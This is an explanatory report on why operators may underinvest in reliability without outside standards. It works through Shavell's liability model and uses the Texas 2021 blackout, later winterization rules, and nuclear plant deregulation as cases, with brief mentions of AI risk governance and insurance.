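# Incentives to invest in reliability when outside standards are weak: power grids, airlines, software and deployed AI

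## How a firm decides how much reliability to pay for

The operator of a system that can fail, meaning the firm or public body that runs it, has to decide how much to spend on keeping it working. For example, a power company decides whether to insulate its pipes against frost, and a software maker decides whether to test for another week or ship today. Economists treat such spending as an investment, in which the operator gives up money, time or output now to make failures rarer or less damaging.

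Economists who study accidents have long asked whether operators spend enough on reliability when nobody outside the firm sets a minimum and checks that it is met. Events such as the Texas blackout of February 2021, when power plants failed in a winter storm, keep reviving the question, and it now arises for artificial intelligence too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law.

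No operator should aim for zero failures, because past some point another dollar spent on prevention saves less than a dollar of damage. An operator that stops short of that point is underinvesting, and the total cost of prevention and failures to everyone is higher than it need be.

### The model and a worked example

The legal economist Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the usual model. A firm spends an amount x on care. The chance of a failure, p(x), falls as x rises, but each further dollar buys a smaller fall. If a failure costs the firm L, the firm chooses x to make

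x + p(x)·L

as small as it can. The spending that is best for everyone comes from the same sum, with the whole harm in place of the firm's own share.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of a failure is p = 0.10/(1+x), where x is the firm's spending on reliability in millions of dollars. A firm that spends nothing has a 10% risk of failure. The first million lowers the risk to 5%, and the second lowers it only to 3.3%. A failure does $360 million of damage. The firm bears $40 million of this in repairs and lost sales, and other people bear the remaining $320 million.

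The firm should stop spending when one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by only one dollar. For this curve, that happens when (1+x)² = 0.10·L. The table gives the result for three values of L. The middle value is for a firm that the law holds liable for everything but that has only $160 million to lose.

| Loss the firm counts | Spending | Risk of failure | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
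| $40 million | $1 million | 5% | $19 million |
| $160 million | $3 million | 2.5% | $12 million |
| $360 million | $5 million | 1.7% | $11 million |

The firm in the top row is acting in its own interest, because spending $5 million would leave it about $2.7 million worse off, even though everyone together would gain $8 million. A partial remedy may also be worth a lot, since moving from the top row to the middle one recovers $7 million of that $8 million. How far this applies to a real system depends on the shape of its curve, which operators often know only roughly.

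### Why the firm's choice can fall short

The gap in the top row comes from external harm, the part of a failure's cost that falls on people other than the operator. In principle, those people could pay the firm to be more careful. In the example, this would reduce their expected losses by about $10.7 million, far more than the firm would need as compensation. The economist Ronald Coase made this kind of private bargain famous. Shavell lists the reasons such bargains rarely happen with accidents. The victims may be too numerous to organise, may not know they face a risk, and often cannot tell in advance who will injure them.

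The law can make the firm pay for the harm it causes, which the bargain does not. Then L rises to $360 million and the firm spends $5 million. But a firm cannot pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes this limit formally. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability, because either would take everything they have. A firm is called judgment-proof when the harm it could cause exceeds its assets, even if it is large. One of Shavell's examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets whose nuclear plant could do billions of dollars of damage.

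In that case, the utility may spend too little on safety once it has the plant, like the firm in the middle row of the table. It may also build a plant that nobody should build. In the worked example, the firm with $160 million to lose expects to pay $7 million, of which $3 million is for prevention and $4 million is for failures. If running the system brings in $9 million, the firm will run it, although even the best-run version costs everyone combined $11 million.

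Such a firm is also unlikely to buy insurance that would cover its victims. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would not otherwise bear. Money spent on care also leaves less for a court to take, which makes care slightly cheaper for the firm. Shavell notes that a judgment-proof firm could therefore even spend too much on care. When failures are unlikely, though, this effect is too small to outweigh the firm's incentive to spend too little.

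When a firm's failures harm its own customers rather than strangers, its incentive to take care depends largely on what those customers know about the risk. In his 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, George Akerlof assumed that sellers know the quality of each car and buyers know only the average. Buyers offer a price that fits the average car, owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls. Shavell applies similar reasoning to safety in his survey. If buyers can see each firm's risk, they add the expected harm to the price and buy where the total is lowest, so firms choose the best level of care even with no law. If buyers know only the average risk across firms, a careful firm cannot charge more than a careless one, and in the model every firm spends nothing on care.

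When failures are rare, underspending on reliability can go unnoticed for years. If the 10% risk in the example is yearly, a manager who spends nothing still has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a failure. Until a failure occurs, the firm's accounts look better than a careful rival's, and investors cannot easily tell whether the better results come from thrift or luck. Optimism also leads firms to underspend. A firm that bears $40 million and thinks every risk is half its true size will spend about $0.4 million instead of $1 million.

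In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) say an investor should weigh risk by subtracting a penalty from the expected return. The penalty is the spread of possible outcomes multiplied by the investor's aversion to risk. They argue that this aversion is low during a period of hype, so money goes to more volatile projects. The formula starts from private returns, so it leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it.

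An insurer could correct some of this by charging careless firms more, but only if it is willing to insure them. Insurance works best when losses occur independently. It works less well for correlated failures, in which many systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a cause. If a hundred plants each have a 5% yearly risk of failure and their failures are unrelated, about five fail in a typical year and an insurer can plan for them. If all hundred depend on the same weak part, none fail in nineteen years out of twenty, and all fail in the other year. The average is still five a year, but the insurer now needs enough money to pay a hundred claims at once, and customers have no working plant to turn to.

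Tomei and colleagues see this problem in AI, where companies in many industries build on the same underlying models, so a fault in one model could spread across those industries. They suggest that catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens, might eventually cover part of the risk. They also think insurers still lack much of the technical and legal groundwork for pricing it.

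### What pushes the other way

Firms spend on reliability even when no one requires it, because a plant that has stopped sells nothing. The $40 million already includes that loss.

Reputation can add much more to a firm's incentive to invest in reliability. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out that the fear of losing customers is enough to keep a firm from cutting quality when the future profits it would lose are worth more than what it would gain. This requires a price well above cost, because otherwise the firm would have little future profit to lose.

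Suppose the firm in the example could quietly cut its spending from $5 million a year to $1 million, and customers would find out after one year and leave for good. The firm would save $4 million. At an interest rate of 10%, future profits of more than $0.4 million a year are worth more than that, so even a modest profit margin gives the firm a reason to maintain quality. But if customers learn of the cut only from a failure, and the chance of a failure is 5% a year, the firm can expect to save money for about twenty years before they leave. Reputation should therefore work much better against frequent small faults than against rare large ones.

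Liability can also give a firm a stronger incentive to invest in reliability than the middle row of the table shows. That row assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if a court finds that it took less than due care. Suppose the court sets due care at $5 million. The firm with $160 million can meet the standard and bear only its own losses, at an expected total of about $5.7 million, or spend $3 million and remain liable, at an expected total of $7 million. It would therefore meet the standard, and would still do so with as little as about $111 million to lose. Shavell argues that negligence reduces the judgment-proof problem in this way, because taking due care removes the firm's liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely.

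A court has more to decide under the negligence rule, because it must determine both how much care the firm should have taken and how much it took. Courts make mistakes, and a firm that fears one may spend more than the standard requires. So the theory does not imply that every firm underinvests.

### Competition, and two kinds of regulation

In theory, competition neither always raises reliability nor always lowers it. It lets customers leave unreliable firms, but it also pushes firms to cut costs. In Shavell's model, perfectly competitive firms take full care when buyers can see the risk and none when they cannot. Competition also shrinks the profit margin that a reputation depends on.

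A monopoly can also provide too little reliability or too much. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) traced the problem to prices, which reflect what quality is worth to the marginal customer, the one closest to leaving, when the total benefit depends on what it is worth to the average customer. For example, a power company might charge everyone the same price and want to keep all its customers. A sturdier network would cost $20 a year per customer. Most customers would pay $50 more for it, but the marginal customer would pay only $10 more. The company can raise its price by only $10, so it does not build the network. If the marginal customer values reliability more than the average customer does, the company provides too much. Opening such a market to rivals could therefore improve reliability or worsen it, depending on who the marginal customers are and what they can observe.

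It matters which kind of regulation a government adds or removes. Economic regulation controls prices and market entry. Safety regulation sets requirements for how safe a system must be and enforces them through inspections and penalties. A legislature can remove price controls without cutting any safety inspectors.

Economic regulation can affect reliability even when the rules don't mention it. Under rate-of-return regulation, a regulator lets a utility charge enough to cover its costs and earn a set return on its capital. A spare transformer therefore increases what the utility may earn, whereas in a free market the utility would depend on customers being willing to pay for it. Spence suggested that rate-of-return regulation may be attractive where quality can vary. However, the regulator needs to know how much the average customer values quality, which it can't learn from prices.

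### What an outsider can do

An external standard is a minimum level of reliability or safety practice that someone outside the operator sets and can check. It is one of several tools, each of which changes a different part of the firm's calculation. The figures below show how each tool affects the firm that bears $40 million of the loss and would otherwise spend $1 million.

| Tool | How it works | In the worked example |
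|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | Sets a floor under spending or practice | The firm must spend $5 million |
| Inspection | Shows whether the firm met the floor | If the fine is $10 million, inspectors must check more than a quarter of firms |
| Penalty | Makes missing the floor costly | If inspectors check one firm in ten, the fine must exceed about $27 million |
| Liability | Makes the firm pay for harm to others | The firm spends $5 million, or $3 million if it has only $160 million to lose |
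| Disclosure | Lets buyers see the risk and choose accordingly | If buyers bear the other $320 million and understand the risk, the firm spends $5 million |
| Payment for availability | Pays the firm to be ready, and stops if it is not | If a failure forfeits $120 million of payments, the firm spends $3 million |

Lawmakers can also strengthen liability where firms are judgment-proof. They can require every entrant to hold a minimum level of assets, though Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may keep out small firms whose activity is worth having. They can also extend liability to a richer party with some control over the risk, such as a large contractor that hires a small one.

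Another option is to make insurance compulsory. In the example, suppose the firm with $160 million must insure the full $320 million of harm to others. If the insurer can see the firm's precautions and sets the premium to match, the firm spends $5 million on them. If the insurer cannot see them, the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, so the firm has only its own $40 million at stake. It then spends $1 million, down from $3 million without insurance. Compulsory insurance can therefore make a system less safe, especially where safety depends on things like staff training, which are harder for an insurer to check than equipment.

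Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between safety rules set in advance and lawsuits after harm occurs. Liability has the advantage when firms understand their own risks better than a regulator could. It also tends to be cheaper to administer, since courts act only after someone is hurt. Rules have the advantage when firms could not pay for the harm they might do, or when victims would probably never sue, perhaps because the harm is spread thinly or nobody can trace its source. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, give court errors as another reason to set safety standards in advance.

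Most dangerous industries are subject to both liability and regulation, and Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows why that often makes sense. In his numerical example, the harm a firm would do ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. Each firm knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the range and has to set one standard for all firms. If the regulator relies on that standard alone, the best it can do is require $86.12 of care per firm, which is too much for the safer firms and too little for the more dangerous ones.

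If firms are also liable for accidents, and each has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued after one, the regulator should lower the standard from $86.12 to $70. The lower standard affects only firms that would do less than about $13,000 of harm, because the threat of a lawsuit already makes the rest spend more. With $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard is $76. With $60,000 and a 50% chance, liability is too weak to make any firm spend more than the minimum, so the best standard is again $86.12.

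## Texas power plants before and after mandatory winter preparation

Before 2021, Texas largely let power companies decide how well to protect their plants from the cold, and relied on very high prices during shortages to reward the plants that kept running. After the blackouts of February 2021, the state required plants to prepare for winter and began inspecting them. The same grid has therefore run with and without an outside standard, although other things changed at the same time.

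Much of winter preparation is protecting small parts, such as sensing lines, the narrow pipes that carry pressure or level signals to a plant's instruments. Little fluid moves through these lines, so they freeze easily, and Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri* lists them among the components most likely to fail in the cold. Owners can insulate small parts, wrap them in electric heating cable, or build shelters to block the wind.

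### How scarcity prices are meant to reward readiness

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state but owns no power plants. Texas has an energy-only market, in which plant owners earn money only from the electricity they sell, apart from some payments for short-term reserves.

Scarcity pricing rewards plants for being ready, because the price of electricity rises automatically as spare capacity runs out. *Profitability and investment risk of Texan power system winterization* (Gruber, Gauster and colleagues, 2021) describes the schedule in force in 2021. Scarcity pricing took effect when spare capacity fell below 8 gigawatts (GW) and reached its cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh) below 2 GW. A large plant produces about 1 GW, and an average Texas home uses 1 MWh in a little under a month.

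Peter Cramton, an economist who sat on ERCOT's board from 2015 to 2021, calculated in *Fostering resiliency with good market design* (2022) that a 1 GW gas plant that ran through all 103 hours of the February 2021 crisis would have earned $927 million. A new plant of that size costs about $958 million to build. An owner that had sold that power in advance and failed to produce it would have lost the same $927 million, because it had to buy the missing power at $9,000 per MWh.

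The price was high but covered only part of the harm of a blackout. Gruber and colleagues divided an estimated $130 billion of damage by the electricity customers went without and got about $87,000 per MWh. By that measure, roughly nine-tenths of the cost was external. The $87,000 figure is an average over a disaster that lasted days, and a short outage would cost much less per MWh.

### Recommendations that lapsed

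After a freeze in 1989, the Texas Public Utility Commission recommended that plant owners prepare better for winter. Hartley, Medlock and Hung (2023), in *The Texas Deep Freeze of February 2021*, quote a later finding that the advice was not mandatory and that owners gradually stopped following it. Many of the generators that failed in 1989 failed again in February 2011, when ERCOT had to cut off up to 4 GW of demand for seven and a half hours.

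Federal investigators then recommended winter preparation again, along with more secure fuel supplies, but the recommendations remained optional. Over the next decade, plants declared that they were ready and ERCOT spot-checked them, as slides from a workshop held by the regional reliability body Texas RE (2016) show.

ERCOT also based its worst-case plan for the winter of 2021 on the 2011 storm. It allowed for the loss of 14 GW of gas, coal and nuclear capacity, assuming that plants would break down at roughly the usual rate. It did not plan for the cold to disable many plants at once. When the 2021 storm came, about 30 GW of gas, coal and nuclear capacity was unavailable.

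### What failed in February 2021

Winter Storm Uri was colder and longer than the 2011 storm. Dallas reached -2°F (-19°C), compared with 13°F (-11°C) in 2011, and Austin stayed below freezing for 162 hours, up from 69. About 61% of Texans heat their homes with electricity, so demand rose as plants failed. Early on February 15, ERCOT began ordering blackouts to keep the whole grid from collapsing. The blackouts lasted 70.5 hours and cut demand by 20 GW at their peak. About 4.5 million customers lost power, and the official death toll was 246.

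Every type of plant had outages. Hartley and colleagues found that gas and wind each made up about 41% of the capacity unavailable at the peak, counting wind turbines at their full rated output. ERCOT had expected little wind power in a winter storm anyway, so the gas failures disrupted its plans more.

Some gas plants froze and others ran out of fuel. Gas production in Texas fell by almost 45% in the week of the storm, partly because equipment at the wells froze and partly because of the blackouts. Many of the compressors that push gas through pipelines run on electricity, and their operators had not registered them as "critical load", the status that protects hospitals from planned cuts. Cutting their power reduced the gas supply, which shut down more gas plants and forced ERCOT to order further cuts. In the 12 hours after the first blackout order, the grid lost another 12.4 GW of gas capacity.

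Registering a gas facility as critical takes a two-page form. The utility Oncor had 35 gas facilities on its critical list before the storm and added 168 more. The gas and power industries had failed to coordinate, and fixing that cost very little compared with insulating a power plant.

### Whether preparation would have paid

Gruber and colleagues asked whether electricity prices of $9,000 per megawatt-hour gave plant owners enough reason to prepare for winter. They used records from Uri to estimate how cold it had to get before each type of plant failed in large numbers, and winter data from 2012 to 2020 to estimate how demand rises in the cold. They then simulated the 2021 grid under 71 years of past weather. Besides Uri, eight cold spells would have caused severe shortages, the most recent in 1989. The 2011 storm was too mild to be one of them.

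They next drew 30 years at random from the weather record and added up what an extra gigawatt of winter-ready capacity would earn in those years, discounting future income at 5% a year. They repeated this 10,000 times. In the September 2021 revision of the paper, the first gigawatt of gas capacity earned $1.06 billion on average, while preparing it cost about $450 million, including work on gas wells or fuel storage. The April 2021 draft put the earnings at $0.98 billion.

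Preparation was therefore profitable on average, but the first gigawatt lost money in 16% of the simulated periods. The tenth lost money in 36.2%, because each plant that keeps running in a freeze makes power less scarce, which lowers the other plants' revenue. Average revenue fell below cost after about the fifteenth gigawatt, or after the seventh if investors discounted future income at 10% instead of 5%. Gruber, Regner and colleagues (2022) reached the same overall conclusion in the *Nature Energy* version, and a companion article, *Risk of winterization cost explains unpreparedness of Texan power system during winter*, repeats the 16% figure.

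An old plant is much more likely to close before such a cold spell comes. Eight cold spells in 71 years is a chance of about 11% a year. If the years are independent, a plant with ten years left has about a 30% chance of never facing one, or 26% if Uri is counted as a ninth. But the cold spells came in clusters, with four between 1979 and 1985 and none from 1990 to 2020. Of the 62 ten-year stretches between 1950 and 2020, 29 (47%) had none.

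The simulated shortages in the eight earlier events lasted 61 hours on average, so by a rough calculation a 1 GW plant would earn about $550 million in a typical one. Because these events are rare, that averages about $62 million a year. Over ten years, discounted at 5%, the total is about $480 million, barely more than the $450 million cost. At 10% it is about $380 million, and the owner loses money on average. Leaving an old gas plant unprepared could therefore be a reasonable commercial decision, even though blackouts cost society far more than preparation does.

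Gruber and colleagues add that an owner who did nothing risked little beyond minor fines and damaged equipment. They also think many owners underestimated the danger, since some plants failed at temperatures they were supposed to withstand. Wind farms support this explanation. They were fairly new and cheap to prepare, and the expected revenue from preparing them was well above the cost, so even a cautious investor should have done it. Yet Hartley and colleagues report that Texas wind turbines were not prepared for winter.

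The profit estimates depend heavily on the failure temperatures, which come from a single storm. In the April draft, the simulated shortages fell by more than two-thirds when all types of plant could withstand another 3°C of cold. The companion article reports that average profits mostly stayed positive when the researchers varied these assumptions.

### The missing insurance

An owner who does not want this risk could in principle sell it to someone else. But Mays, Craig and colleagues argue that investors in markets like Texas's tend to underinvest in resilience because they are averse to risk and cannot trade enough of it away.

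Suppose a buyer offered the owner of the 1 GW plant $50 million a year for 30 years in exchange for power at an ordinary price during any freeze. The owner would give up uncertain income averaging about $62 million a year for fixed payments that would arrive whether or not a freeze came. Those payments would be worth about $770 million today, well above the cost of preparing. The buyer would avoid paying $9,000 per megawatt-hour. The contract would also make preparing the plant, which is safer for the grid, the cautious choice for the owner. An owner who now loses no money by doing nothing would have to buy replacement power at freeze prices if the unprepared plant failed.

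The natural buyers are the retailers that sell electricity to homes, but they have limited reason to buy this much cover. When a home loses power, its retailer supplies no electricity and usually owes the customer nothing. Mays and colleagues discuss requiring retailers to sign contracts in advance and compensating customers for the power they do not receive. Whoever had to pay that compensation would have a reason to insure against blackouts.

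Households bore some of the risk. The retailer Griddy charged its 29,000 customers the wholesale price plus $10 a month. Days before the blackouts, it urged them to switch to a company with fixed prices, partly because it would have to cover any bills they could not pay. About 10,000 switched. Cramton proposes a voluntary market in which companies could trade electricity up to 48 months ahead. That would help with ordinary price swings, but it would cover at most four years of an investment that may take decades to pay off.

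### Other explanations for the failure

Hartley and colleagues put more weight on fuel supply than on plant owners' incentives. They calculated that stored gas could have replaced all the lost production if the delivery equipment had kept running. But the three largest storage fields, with 47% of the state's working storage capacity, used electric compressors. A higher electricity price would not have helped a plant that could not get gas.

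Fuel problems explain only part of the failure. ERCOT attributed 53% of the lost capacity to weather, 14% to equipment and 12% to fuel. Among gas plants, about a third of the lost capacity was due to fuel. Hartley and colleagues also found that some power cuts would have been necessary even if no more plants had failed after February 14.

Cramton argues that Texas generators already had as strong an incentive to perform as any in the world, and that the weakness was in their gas suppliers' contracts. Gas prices rose about a hundredfold during the storm, but many suppliers that failed to deliver avoided paying compensation by invoking force majeure, a clause that excuses a company for failures caused by events beyond its control. Frozen equipment counted as such an event, so gas producers had less to lose from being unprepared than power plants did.

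The economist Andrew Kleit, writing for the Cato Institute in 2023, blames unprepared gas generators first. He also sees a wider problem that economists call "missing money". Politicians rarely let the price of electricity rise to what customers would pay to avoid a blackout, so plant owners earn too little from shortages to justify enough capacity. He thinks $9,000 was perhaps the lowest credible estimate of what customers would pay. Hirs, in *Root Causes and Fallout from the Deadly Texas Power Failure of 2021*, similarly argues that average wholesale prices were too low for generators in eight of the ten years before Uri.

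Low average prices could explain why owners had little cash to spend or expected to close plants early, but they do not change the return on winter preparation, which depends on the price during a freeze. After Uri, regulators lowered the cap on that price from $9,000 to $5,000. If everything else in Gruber and colleagues' model stayed the same, the first gigawatt of gas would now earn about $0.59 billion instead of $1.06 billion, and only the first several gigawatts would be worth preparing. If prices were all that mattered, plants should have become less reliable in the cold.

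### The mandatory rule and the storms since

In June 2021 a new law, Senate Bill 3, directed the Public Utility Commission of Texas to require winter preparation. The commission's *Order Adopting New 16 TAC § 25.55* (2021) created the first rule that October. Owners had to carry out the recommendations made after the 2011 storm, fix the problems that Uri had exposed, and swear before a notary that they had done so. A second order in September 2022 replaced this rule with a fuller standard.

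The maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day, while the Texas Administrative Code caps fines for most other serious violations at $25,000. An owner that ignored one violation for a 90-day winter could owe $90 million. The Texas Utilities Code's *Weather Emergency Preparedness* section requires the commission to fine violators that do not fix the problem within a reasonable time, so an owner that responds promptly may pay nothing.

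David Kezell, who runs ERCOT's inspection programme, reports in *2026 Summer Weatherization Workshop* (2026) that ERCOT had carried out 4,588 inspections by the end of the 2025–26 winter, including 2,990 at power plants and other generation sites. The number of sites that needed extra time to correct a problem fell from 75 in the winter of 2022–23 to none in 2025–26. Owners can expect an inspection much sooner than a severe freeze, which may be decades away.

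The table shows the largest share of capacity out of service in each of seven storms. It covers plants that can run on demand, mainly gas, coal and nuclear, and leaves out wind and solar. The severity scores come from February slides by ERCOT's chief executive (Vegas, 2026) and April slides by Kezell.

| Storm | Date | Peak share out of service | Severity, February slides | Severity, April slides |
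|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uri | February 2021 | 33.07% | 2,886.5 | 2,886.5 |
| Landon | February 2022 | 12.57% | 323.5 | 323.5 |
| Elliott | December 2022 | 18.63% | 763 | 763 |
| Heather | January 2024 | 10.52% | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Enzo | January 2025 | 9.90% | 209 | 475 |
| Kingston | February 2025 | 7.74% | 186 | 466.5 |
| Fern | January 2026 | 7.07% | 387 | 722 |

ERCOT emphasises that Fern had the smallest share of outages, but the importance of this depends on how severe the storm was. Fern's severity score rose from 387 in the February presentation to 722 in the April one. By the February score, Fern was about half as severe as Elliott, so milder weather might explain much of the drop in outages from 18.63% in Elliott to 7.07% in Fern. By the April score, the two storms were nearly equal, and the drop looks like a real improvement. The scores for Enzo and Kingston also rose, to more than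 double their earlier values, while the four older scores stayed the same. Neither presentation gives a formula for the score or a reason for the change.

Heather provides a better comparison, because its score is the same in both. It was more severe than Elliott, but 10.52% of capacity was out of service, compared with 18.63% during Elliott. Between the two storms, ERCOT completed its first full winter of inspections under the stricter rule. Elliott came more than a year after the first rule and still caused more outages than the milder Landon, so the early requirements did not solve the problem.

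No storm since 2021 has been nearly as severe as Uri, whose score is more than twice Heather's. The results are good evidence that plants now cope better with moderately severe cold, but much weaker evidence of how they would perform in another storm like Uri.

### What else changed

Uri itself may have changed what owners did. Some who had underestimated the cold would probably have prepared after the storm even without a rule. But many plants that failed in 1989 failed again in 2011, so experience alone had not been enough before. Federal regulators also began approving their own cold-weather standards for generators in 2023.

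ERCOT now runs the grid more cautiously too, keeping more power in reserve and using its ability to order plants to start earlier, as ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) describes. Starting early may prevent some failures, because sensing lines are prone to freezing when a plant starts up in the cold. ERCOT also pays some plants to store backup fuel, which kept 340 megawatts running during Fern when gas was short, but that is too little power to explain a large fall in outages.

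Texas has also added 31 GW of solar power, 17 GW of batteries and 3 GW of gas since 2021, according to an analysis by The Cannon Online. Batteries can prevent a blackout when other plants fail, but they do not stop a gas plant from freezing, so they help explain why the lights stayed on during Fern more than why fewer plants broke down. The same analysis projects that a severe storm could still cause about 12 hours of outages today, and nearly 24 by 2030.

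Fern was also an easier test than Uri. Extreme cold lasted one to three days in Texas, compared with three to five or more in 2021, according to Gamarra (2026). Demand was below ERCOT's forecast because many schools and businesses closed and clouds kept some areas warmer. Texas had no emergency alerts or systemwide blackout, but operators elsewhere in North America declared 26 alerts, and the head of the continent's reliability body called the storm a near miss.

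The gas industry remains harder to assess. Texas now has winter rules for gas facilities and has registered many of them as critical load, but a different agency, the Railroad Commission, enforces the rules. Its elected commissioners depend on campaign money, much of it from oil and gas companies, and Kleit reports claims that the rules have large loopholes.

### Paying for promises and fining failures

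Unlike Texas, many other American grids use capacity payments. Generators receive a regular income for promising, often three years in advance, to be available when the grid needs them. This reduces the owner's risk, because the money arrives even in years without a freeze. *Beyond capacity* (Shu and Mays, 2022) notes that these schemes usually impose one standard obligation, whereas an efficient market would offer many kinds of contract to suit different tolerances for risk.

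A capacity payment does little for reliability unless the plant's owner loses money for failing to deliver the promised power. Hartley and colleagues point out that Texas had enough plants in 2021, but too many could not run. Extra plants built to the same standard would probably have frozen too.

PJM, which runs the grid across parts of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, had both payments and penalties for generators when Winter Storm Elliott struck in December 2022. Under its rules, generators that fell short owed nearly $1.8 billion to those that delivered more than they had promised. The penalties had not kept enough plants running. Generators contested them, and federal regulators were still deciding who owed what when Kleit wrote in 2023. An owner that expects to negotiate its penalty down has less reason to prepare. Very large penalties can also bankrupt an owner, which leaves other companies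 to cover the unpaid share.

The Texas rule avoids some of these difficulties because inspectors check the plant before the storm, when the owner can still fix it. But inspectors can check only for known weaknesses, while a penalty for failing to deliver applies whatever the cause.

In 2023, Texas legislators authorised another scheme, the Performance Credit Market, which would pay generators for what they produced during perhaps the 60 hours of highest demand each year. Kleit likes the design because generators would make no advance promises that someone would have to enforce. It looks weaker as a reward for winter preparation, because in a year without a severe freeze a plant could earn the full payment without showing that it can run at -2°F.

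## Nuclear plants and airlines that met competition while safety rules stayed

Texas power plants faced competition without a winter standard. The American airline and nuclear power industries also moved from controlled prices to competition, but each kept a safety regulator that could inspect operators and shut them down. Congress began letting airlines choose their own fares and routes in 1978, and between 1999 and 2007 utilities sold almost half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that depend on market prices. If competition alone made operators careless, accidents should have become more common in both industries.

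Some policymakers expected the companies buying the reactors to ignore safety, while others expected them to manage the plants better and so make them safer (Hausman, 2014, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*).

### What a shutdown costs a reactor's owner

Until the end of 1998, traditional utilities owned every commercial reactor in the United States. State commissions kept most of these utilities under rate-of-return regulation. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, explain why this gave a utility little reason to keep its reactor running. When a reactor broke down, the utility ran a more expensive plant instead, and the commission raised prices to cover the difference. Commissions could refuse to pass on the cost of bad management but rarely did, because mismanagement was hard to tell from bad luck and they did not want to appear to put output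 before safety.

Utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors studied in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* to independent power producers, which earn money only from the electricity they sell. The paper notes that the cost of poor operation shifted from electricity customers to shareholders.

At a wholesale price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a plant with two reactors and 2,000 megawatts of capacity takes in $120,000 an hour. When the plant shuts down, the owner loses nearly all of that, because fuel costs only about $7 per megawatt-hour and the staff must still be paid. On these figures, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that stands idle for a year costs its owner about $460 million.

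Davis and Wolfram collected 40 years of data on each reactor's monthly output and compared sold and unsold reactors before and after the sales. They controlled for permanent differences between reactors and for anything that affected the whole industry in a given month. A sale raised a reactor's output by about 10 percentage points of its capacity, at a time when unsold reactors were running at about 87%. Most of the gain came from fewer and shorter outages. The extra electricity was worth about $2.5 billion a year. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation*, a 2019 replication, also found a substantial increase in output.

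Part of the gain at the sold reactors could be a recovery from an unusually bad period, because ten American reactors had outages of a year or more between 1996 and 1998, and seven of these were later sold. When Davis and Wolfram excluded those outages, the estimated gain shrank somewhat but remained large. Buyers also had little chance to pick the reactors with the most room to improve, because in nearly every state either all of the reactors were sold or none were.

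A reactor's owner can face the same incentive without competition. From 1988, California paid the utility that owned the Diablo Canyon plant a fixed rate for each kilowatt-hour it produced, and the plant's output rose substantially. By the end of 1990, sixty reactors in sixteen states were under some kind of incentive scheme, with mixed success.

Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, extended the comparison to nearly all the world's nuclear plants and found that electricity reforms came with large improvements in reliability in the United States and Canada, but modest or no improvements elsewhere. Benson suggests that reforms work best when the plant's owner keeps the extra revenue.

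### Whether safety improved or only held steady

An owner could raise output by putting off repairs, so higher output doesn't prove that a reactor is safer. Hausman therefore looked at safety records directly. She compared the change at sold reactors with the change over the same period at reactors that stayed under price control, so that nationwide trends would cancel out.

The measures Hausman describes in an article for the London School of Economics include initiating events (unplanned changes in power that point to a malfunction), fires, the regulator's more serious enforcement actions, and workers' radiation dose. All of her measures fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but the pattern held when she varied the method.

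Davis and Wolfram made a similar check using "scrams", the automatic shutdowns that a reactor's safety systems trigger. They counted 831 between 1999 and 2009, or 0.73 per reactor per year. Scrams became less common after a plant was sold, though the drop falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.09). The data rule out an increase of more than 5%, which is notable because the new owners seem to have cut staff. Average employment fell by 18% at the six sold plants with records, compared with 6.5% at 24 utility plants.

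The size of the safety improvement is in dispute. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the evidence on initiating events and corrected what they considered errors in data and method. The improvement became much smaller and less statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in a comment in the same volume of the journal.

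Two lucky years could look like a lasting improvement. At 0.73 scrams per reactor per year, the 48 sold reactors would have about 35 scrams a year in total, and chance alone would commonly move that total up or down by six. The timing also counts a little against Hausman's explanation. Half of the sales had taken place by 2001, so a change in owners' incentives should have begun to show well before 2008, unless new management takes many years to have an effect.

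But even if the sales did not change the number of unplanned shutdowns per year, the results count against the prediction that competition would make reactors less safe. The sold reactors ran for about a tenth more hours, so they would have had fewer shutdowns per hour of operation.

Hausman's explanation is that faults that endanger the public often stop the plant too, so an owner who wants to sell more electricity has a reason to prevent them. That incentive is weaker for equipment needed only in a disaster. A pump that circulates cooling water every day costs its owner money as soon as it fails, but a backup generator can stay broken for years without reducing sales, unless an inspector finds the fault and orders the plant to close.

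Hausman also thinks her result depends heavily on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to shut down plants it considers unsafe, and might not hold under weaker rules. The law limits what an owner would pay after a catastrophe, so the owner's private incentive is too weak on its own. She warns that the owner of a plant close to retirement has few future profits to protect and might skip some repairs. None of her measures captures the risk of a meltdown directly, so she has to presume that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a very large one.

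### Inspections by other companies

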